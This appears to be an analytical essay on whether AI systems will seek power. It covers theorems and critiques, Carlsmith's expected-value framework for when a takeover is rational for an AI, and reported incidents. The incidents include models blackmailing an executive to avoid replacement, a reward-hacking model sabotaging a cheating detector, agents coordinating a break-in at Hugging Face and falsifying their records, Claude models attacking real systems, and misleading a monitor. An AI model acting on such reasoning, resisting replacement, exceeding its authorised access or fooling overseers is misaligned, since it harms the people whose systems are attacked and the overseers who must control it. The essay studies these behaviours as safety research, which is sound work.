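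Power here means the ability to do well at whatever goal an agent happens to have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward, because the agent cannot leave for a better state. A state from which the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorem does not depend on anyone choosing preferences at random. Suppose the agent at the fork values A at 10, B at 7, C at 4 and D at 1, so it wants to go left. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes. A gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent would go right. These counts are the same for any four different numbers.

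Turner and colleagues mean something similar when they say that power-seeking is optimal for "most" reward functions. They consider all the ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the states, and ask which choice is optimal under most of these arrangements. Their proof pairs every arrangement under which the path with fewer options is better with another under which the path with more options is better. At the fork, for instance, swapping the values of A and B makes an agent that would go left go right instead. The path with more options is therefore optimal under at least as many arrangements as the path with fewer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli later showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least three quarters of the arrangements in the earlier paper's small example.

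The result also applies to environments far larger than a fork. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would avoid being caught, even if the rewards had nothing to do with the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues' proof relies on strong assumptions. Its agents always choose perfectly, see the whole state of their surroundings, and live in a world with a finite number of states. The conclusion about shutdown also assumes the agents are very patient. Real AI systems meet none of these conditions exactly, though Turner and Tadepalli extended the work to agents that choose less than perfectly.

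The assumption about goals is harder to avoid. In a footnote to a later version of the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe what a trained agent wants, and admit that this is sometimes untrue. Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards strengthen whatever patterns of thought led to them, and that these patterns may amount to a goal other than reward. He concluded that training with rewards does not, in general, produce an agent that pursues reward.

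Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that AI would take resources from people. They said they did not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem proves much less than the takeover argument requires. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales will try to put itself in a good position to do so, which counts as seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense. An agent could even resist shutdown without wanting to take control from anyone. Thorstad is right, and the point is largely consistent with what Turner and colleagues wrote, since they kept the claim about resources separate from what they had proved.

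He also describes a way to reverse the theorem's prediction. Replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between forever but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and lies to the left of the fork, with B, C and D on the right, a random agent's favourite state will be in Dreamland about 97 times in 100. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem must either accept this result, in which case there is a simple way to make AI harmless, or reply that a sensible agent would see all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. He has some sympathy for the reply, but if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the number of states outside shutdown should.

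Dreamland shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes, though it would not work as a safety measure. A defender of the theorem could answer that companies give AI goals concerning things like software and sales, which the AI can affect only while it is running. That is a sensible reason to expect some resistance to shutdown, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's likely goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

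Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, and we learn little about what it will do by rearranging them. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them he would choose a crime. That is three in four, the same proportion as at the fork, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from a process that made the other arrangements unlikely.

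*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 post by Carlsmith, credits Ben Garfinkel with a similar comparison. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work, because somebody arranged its parts on purpose. The worry about alignment is that developers can't yet arrange an AI's goals with the same control. Carlsmith calls this "a notably open empirical question".

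This is the strongest objection to using the theorem as a prediction. The count of possible goals is a rough guide to what will happen if developers have little control over an AI's goals, but it hardly matters if they have a lot. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to leave an AI's goals to chance, but it is not evidence that training leaves them to chance.

### What if the goals really were random?

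Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. He finds much less convergence than Bostrom did.

In a single choice between two acts with different expected results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she might like calculating the digits of pi and have to decide whether to stop and use humanity's atoms for something else. Taking the atoms might help her calculate, but she might also hate the interruption. Gallow lets her care about anything her choice would change, including how she reaches a result.

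With three or more options, Sia becomes somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act with one certain result might be wonderful or terrible by her standards, whereas an act with many possible results tends to average out near the middle. The more certain act therefore has a better chance of being the best option, and also of being the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This tendency doesn't favour self-improvement or new technology, since their results are often hard to predict.

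Gallow does find that Sia tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices, as the agent at the fork did. Suppose that each day, for many days, she can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. She will very probably wait on the first day, because her favourite prize is probably a later one. But this preference is not the same as a wish to survive. Suppose instead that Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette that leads to the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play roulette.

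These tendencies can also work against each other. A plan to gain power may open up more choices but leave more to chance, and Gallow said in an online exchange about his draft that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. Even when Sia is more likely to take one action than another, it may be unlikely to take either. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

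Gallow agrees with Bostrom that in many situations Sia would tend to keep her present desires, because her future self will pursue them only if she still has them. This might make her resist attempts to retrain her. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper with Helena Ward and Jen Semler among its authors, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

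Random desires are a poor model of what a commercial AI would want, and Gallow himself doubts that training would leave desires to chance. A company might train an AI to increase its profits over several years, and such an AI would have far more use for money and computing power than one that only wanted to dance the Macarena. Gallow's results refute the idea that intelligence and rationality alone make an AI dangerous, but they apply much less to AI that companies have trained to produce large, lasting effects.

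### Tarsney's middle position

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks Bostrom's claim contains some truth, but less than people often assume. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make outcomes more or less likely. The agents he considers can have any preferences about outcomes, as long as they care about something and choose whatever gives them the best expected result.

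If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the first. If that position gives the agent more control over every outcome, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small sacrifice or risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can do nothing, which leads to about the same result as being destroyed, or it can do other things.

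Most real choices involve trade-offs, and it may then be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. For example, an agent might have one of two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. With a veto, it rules out one outcome, and one of the other three happens at random. With a boost, it raises the chance of one outcome to a half, and the other three have a chance of one sixth each.

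An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should choose the veto, which guarantees that it will be satisfied, whereas the boost would leave a one-in-six chance of the outcome it hates. But an agent that wants only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a one-in-two chance of success instead of one in three under the veto. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every pair of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

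The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The veto and the boost become irrelevant because the agent could choose its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near such control and trying to get it is dangerous. In that world, the general usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what an AI will do.

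It is sometimes possible to gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. But people who wanted different toppings and would not give way could not all have such power. Similarly, if an AI's goals conflicted with human wishes, it might have to weaken human control to achieve those goals.

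Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and says he is unsure how hard alignment will be. But he argues that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

### When a takeover would be worth it to an AI

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now asks when it would be rational for an AI to try to take power, given everything it cares about.

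An AI would seek power only if it makes plans, considers plans that involve taking power, and sticks to one long enough to carry it out. It also has to care about results far enough in the future for the power to be useful. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, hacking into extra computers may take too long to help. Carlsmith thinks companies are on course to build agents that meet these conditions, or come close.

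Such an agent would still have to prefer a takeover to its best alternative. Carlsmith's framework comes down to a comparison of expected values. A takeover attempt is rational for the AI if

p × success + (1 − p) × failure > cooperating

where p is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. "Success" is what the power would be worth to it, minus its dislike of anything it would have to do along the way. "Failure" is the value of trying and being stopped, and "cooperating" is the value of its best option that does not involve seizing power. Here are two invented cases, with values on a scale from 0 to 100:

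| | Contented AI | Frustrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 100 | 100 |
| Value of failure | 0 | 0 |
| Value of cooperating | 80 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 20% |
| Expected value of an attempt | 60 | 20 |
| Rational choice | Cooperate | Attempt a takeover |

Both AIs would find power equally useful, but only the frustrated one tries to take it, even though it is less likely to succeed. It gets so little from cooperating that any chance of success above 10 per cent is enough. The contented AI would need a chance above 80 per cent because it already gets most of what it wants.

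If the contented AI's chance of success rose to 95 per cent, the expected value of an attempt would be 95, and it would try too. As the chance of success approaches 100 per cent, the prospect of failure has almost no effect on the calculation, and even a slight preference for success is enough to make the AI try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky depends heavily on an AI being able to take over easily and in many different ways.

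The number of routes to power matters because the AI may be averse to some of them. Suppose the only route involves deceiving people, and the contented AI dislikes deception enough to take 30 points off the value of success. It would then cooperate even if it were certain to win, because success would be worth 70 and cooperation 80. But an AI with many routes might find one that required no deception, or a trick that it did not define as deception. Training an AI to avoid particular kinds of bad behaviour therefore offers more protection when it has few options.

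Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This is rational only if the takeover carries almost no risk. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made the paperclip, and a takeover attempt has a 1 per cent chance of ending with somebody destroying the paperclip. The AI then has a 99.9 per cent chance of success if it leaves the world alone, and at most a 99 per cent chance if it attempts a takeover.

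The value of cooperating is probably the hardest number to estimate. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post thought it would be close to zero, because he expected such an AI's values to have almost nothing in common with human values. Another replied that an AI could sell its labour and legally buy a huge number of paperclips, without fighting a war against humans and other AIs that would be expensive and might end with the AI being shut down. That is a good reason for a patient AI to cooperate, but only if people let it keep what it earns and it expects them to continue.

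Carlsmith's framework suggests several ways to reduce the danger without giving an AI perfect values. Better security makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed, and training can give the AI scruples or make it more content with its job. Societies prevent theft in a similar way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Still, Carlsmith expects that people will probably come to depend on such measures to stay in control. Even if no AI could take over alone, the AI systems that people use to guard other AIs might act together or separately stop taking orders.

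### Would an AI that understands morality act on it?

Thorstad thinks language models make extreme goals less likely, because they already have a good grasp of morality. He tested this on a story from Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks the machine gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and asked if it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering.

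Thorstad makes a similar point about agents that learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He notes that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as AI systems learn from a wider range of situations.

This argument is persuasive against the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally. When a language model plans an agent's actions, its understanding of a request affects what the agent does. A model that knows why people want to cure cancer is therefore much less likely to misread the request as Russell's machine did.

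But understanding values is different from acting on them. Bank robbers generally know that robbery is wrong, just as Carlsmith's banana-collecting agent understood human wishes. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about fairness and other people, and knowing what fairness is would not be enough to stop him.

Thorstad (2024) drew the same distinction in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He cites evidence that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgements, but he treats the motivation to follow them as a separate matter. On motivation, he says only that anyone who expects superintelligent AI to lack it has to argue for that view. This is a fair demand to make of people who claim that disaster is the default, but it is not evidence that superintelligent AI will have the motivation.

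GPT-4o's refusal cannot settle the matter, because a model that had only learned which answers people like would have refused just as one that cared about patients would. The question was also hypothetical, and the model had nothing to gain by saying yes. Training may even widen the gap between what a model says and what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalizing power-seeking may reward a system for hiding it, and Carlsmith had made a similar point about lying.

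An AI that cared about people would place less value on a successful takeover, because of what it would have to do to them, and more on cooperating. Understanding morality without caring about it would change neither value. It might even raise the AI's chance of success, since the AI could predict which plans people would object to and hide them. Thorstad's evidence is therefore reassuring only if the training that teaches models to give good answers also makes them behave well. It probably does to some extent, because companies train models on their actions as well as their answers. A better test is how a model behaves when it could further its goals by doing something it can identify as wrong.

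## What the behaviour of present systems shows

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which Anthropic's researchers gave 16 leading models the chance to protect themselves by doing something they could identify as wrong. In the main scenario, a model handled email for an invented company and was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning this aim, that an executive called Kyle would replace the model at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

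The researchers then varied the story. Models still sometimes blackmailed Kyle when they faced only replacement or only a conflict with the company's new aims. They almost never did so when they faced neither. Instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers had put the affair in the model's inbox and closed off most other ways of avoiding replacement, and they knew of no similar case outside a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test.

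In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025), a study of how training might produce misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it privately reasoned about hiding its true aims roughly half the time. It also deliberately weakened a program for detecting cheating in 12 per cent of attempts when asked to help write one.

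Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked better. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The study supports Christiano's worry that reward hacking can lead to something worse. It also shows that the worse behaviour is not inevitable, since it depended on whether the model had learned to treat cheating as forbidden.

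### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading human motives into results like these. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused excitement by signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but when he studied films of Nim, he saw that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

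Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats some of these mistakes. In their view, it relies too much on striking anecdotes, describes behaviour in words that presuppose a motive, and often lacks control conditions, which would show whether a model behaves the same way without the supposed cause. They don't deny that an AI could scheme, and they want better experiments partly because the danger could be serious.

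The complaint about controls applies only partly to the blackmail study, because Lynch and colleagues did test a version with no threat and no conflict. But a model trained on many thrillers might blackmail Kyle because that is what happens next in such a story. The blackmail would still harm a real person, but we could expect it mainly in situations that resemble fiction, whereas a model determined to survive might try it anywhere.

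Later experiments were better at isolating causes. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared models that cheated equally often but had received different instructions about cheating, so the cheating alone could not explain the difference in their other behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic replayed records of real incidents and changed one detail at a time. In these incidents, AI agents had attacked several organisations without anyone designing a scenario to prompt the attacks.

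### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Each agent had to attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Around 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not lead to the flag.

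Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages in a shared system for installing software, and it asked for help there. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the system as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

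The agents divided the work. One with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. They developed conventions for claiming jobs, vetoing plans and telling others to stop. At least 19 published keys so that others could check who had sent a message. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer was told that its sacrifice would help hundreds, and it reasoned that "continuity and fairness" required it to keep its promise.

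Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a program would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a program that was not running, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about it.

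The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned obtaining passwords or computing resources that the agents could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, though many shared their discoveries when they had nothing to gain.

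Their reasoning also shows that they could tell they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, on the grounds that this would manipulate a person, although the same agent had found the first way into Hugging Face. No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered doing so.

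At least 96 agents falsified part of the record of their own commands. The cases the investigators found were small trials of a technique for fooling the scoring program, and the agents seldom wrote about deceiving people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

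The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because they come from the board itself and from nearly complete transcripts. The account of the agents' motives is less certain. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, so the investigators couldn't test it. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent, for much of the reading, and found that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material, and the two sides agreed in advance on seven questions. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page objected that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had twice invited them back to see more data. But the investigation's terms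 excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse.

### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, after a search that eventually covered 481 million transcripts. In every case, a model had to find a flag on an invented company's computers as an exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

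| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | They were simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | They were part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
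| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one, and deleted user records | They were real but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information | They were part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Anthropic at first thought these were mainly operational failures and that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It revised this view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now described the behaviour as misaligned, and said that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards whatever would let it continue and that Claude had been reckless about the harm.

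The Mythos 5 case worried the company most. The model needed an account to publish its software on PyPI, a public library from which most Python programmers install code. It spent hours trying to get one, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it noted that PyPI's defences seemed "like the REAL internet" and that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, but in its next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

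To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. The company then reran the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent without them, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. When told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the software by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

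This is much better evidence than the model's own account, because the researchers could see what changed its actions. It suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the danger but gave it little weight unless the proof was overwhelming. It remains unclear whether the model "knew" that the environment was real and hid it. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and these sometimes indicated that the environment was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because the tools can produce false descriptions.

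The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added a banner to the company's system stating that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and it did little beyond reading. The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

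Anthropic called the incidents serious but found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden evidence or pursued any goal except the flag. Those conclusions do not cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model's actions cannot be blamed on a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to deceive a real developer and press them into approving malicious code.

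### Power-seeking, recklessness or bad locks?

The agents gathered passwords, administrator rights and internet access that nobody had given them, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. This was power-seeking in a modest sense. A takeover would require more, such as an agent that kept seeking power after its task no longer required it, or that resisted correction. There is little evidence of that. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating apparently stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the test.

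The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain as the pursuit of a task, because an agent that sacrifices its own chance of success to help hundreds of strangers is not simply trying to get a high score. It may have been following habits from training, since an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Nearly all the agents were also copies of one model, and many faced the same problem. None of this amounts to AI systems taking sides against humans. But whatever the explanation, a company could not have relied on these agents to report each other.

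Reckless pursuit of the task best fits the evidence from the Claude incidents. Anthropic reran the internal model's session after adding a command that let it abandon a broken task without penalty. Once its original target had disappeared, the model quit within four steps every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during the real incident, but the quit command did not work. An agent that valued access to other people's computers for its own sake would have had no reason to quit.

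Security specialists have a simpler explanation, which is that containment failed. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports this. It records that agents had used the same software system to send each other messages in May, and had broken into it and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI cleared the system and restarted its experiments days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company did not know the attack on Hugging Face was happening. Anthropic also believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

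Weak security explains how the agents reached real systems, but not what they did there. An employee who finds the neighbour's door open can still decide not to go in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The three explanations can all be partly true, so it is useful to ask how much of the behaviour would remain if each supposed cause were removed.

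Experiments could answer this. Researchers could give agents solvable tasks, or an honest way to quit, and see if they still break out. If they mostly don't, impossible tasks and an urge to finish caused the behaviour. Researchers could also leave passwords where an agent can find them once it has finished its work. An agent that collected and kept them would be much more worrying than one that took them only when stuck. Another test would vary whether a person or only a program could see what the agent was doing, because an agent that behaves well only when people are watching may be hiding its aims from them.

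There is already some evidence about where the behaviour comes from. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board on which other agents had left notes. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. This comparison has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and its result agrees with the November 2025 study. The comparison doesn't establish what caused the real attack, because it used Anthropic's models. Testing OpenAI's own model would be much more informative. In July METR had urged companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

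If the agents were seeking power in the stronger sense, more capable successors would probably become better at choosing when to act, so a fall in the number of incidents would be weak evidence of safety. If they were reckless, people would have a better chance of training the fault away, because reckless agents make little effort to hide it. The harm could still grow in the meantime, since a more capable agent can do more damage in pursuit of a high score. Such an agent might also work around overseers who prevented it from getting that score, even if it had no wider ambition.

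Better isolation would help in all three cases, but only while people can build barriers faster than models find ways through them. The OpenAI agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Cotra, writing in her own name in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that agents trained to succeed at tasks will sometimes override limits they can recognise, and that large groups of them can do so together, but not that these were early takeover attempts. Christiano's account of reward hacking predicts such overrides, but it also predicts agents that undermine human control over long periods, which nobody has found yet.

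### Are newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the situations in which its models had misbehaved. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. Another set of tasks, in areas such as software and data engineering, required it to probe or break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. The percentages are the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

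| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table were far less likely than the earlier ones to try to leave the sandbox. The hacking exercise is less encouraging, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an unusually bad model rather than the end of a steady decline in behaviour. The rates may be higher than in real use, because an automated examiner was set up to provoke misbehaviour.

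Scores for biased reasoning show clearer signs of improvement. Anthropic tested its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5 and between 4.5 and 5.9 for most older models.

All these results come from simulations, and a model may act differently if it detects signs of a test. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far its findings apply to the real world.

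A model's suspicion that its situation is staged can distort results in either direction. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle far less often when it concluded that it was being tested. On the real internet, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated and kept attacking them. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks examiners are judging its character, and worse if it thinks it is playing a harmless game. A low score for harmful behaviour could therefore reflect better values or a better guess about what the examiners wanted.

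XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. There is some direct evidence for training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on scenarios it had kept out of training, but those scenarios were simulated too. Checking how models behave in ordinary work would help because there are fewer signs of a test, although dangerous opportunities are also rarer there.

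Such checks need monitors that the model can't mislead. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. Other monitors did much better, including newer ones that can block an action before it happens.

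### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that ran through all of a model's behaviour. It also expected its safeguards to stop most of the harm if it was wrong. The limitations it listed included the possibility that its models recognised tests more often than it believed.

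Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

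The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers said its comments had not changed their conclusions. They were judging a written argument, so their criticism doesn't show that the models were secretly misaligned.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement. If the models were safe because their values were good, the next generation might be safe too, as long as training kept working. If they were safe mainly because they couldn't yet do enough harm, each gain in capability would weaken the case for their safety, and Anthropic would need better evidence about its models' values or its ability to stop them.

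## Whether superior intelligence would be enough to take control

If present models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, as METR's reviewers thought, the danger depends on what a more capable model could do. People who fear takeover think a system with enough skill at planning, research, persuasion and hacking could get anything else it needed. Their critics think power depends on money, institutions, physical equipment and other people's cooperation, and that an extremely clever AI could lack all of them.

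Narayanan is the best-known of these critics, and the title of his 2026 interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, sums up his position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Kapoor had earlier objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. If AI is a tool, it becomes a rival to its users only if it acts for itself and they can't stop it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Someone brilliant at chess gains little power from it, but someone brilliant at negotiating, making money and winning people's loyalty often gains a lot. People who fear an AI takeover usually mean the second kind of intelligence. An AI that had it could gain some power almost by definition, so the real disagreement is about whether anyone will build one and how much power it could gain before people stopped it.

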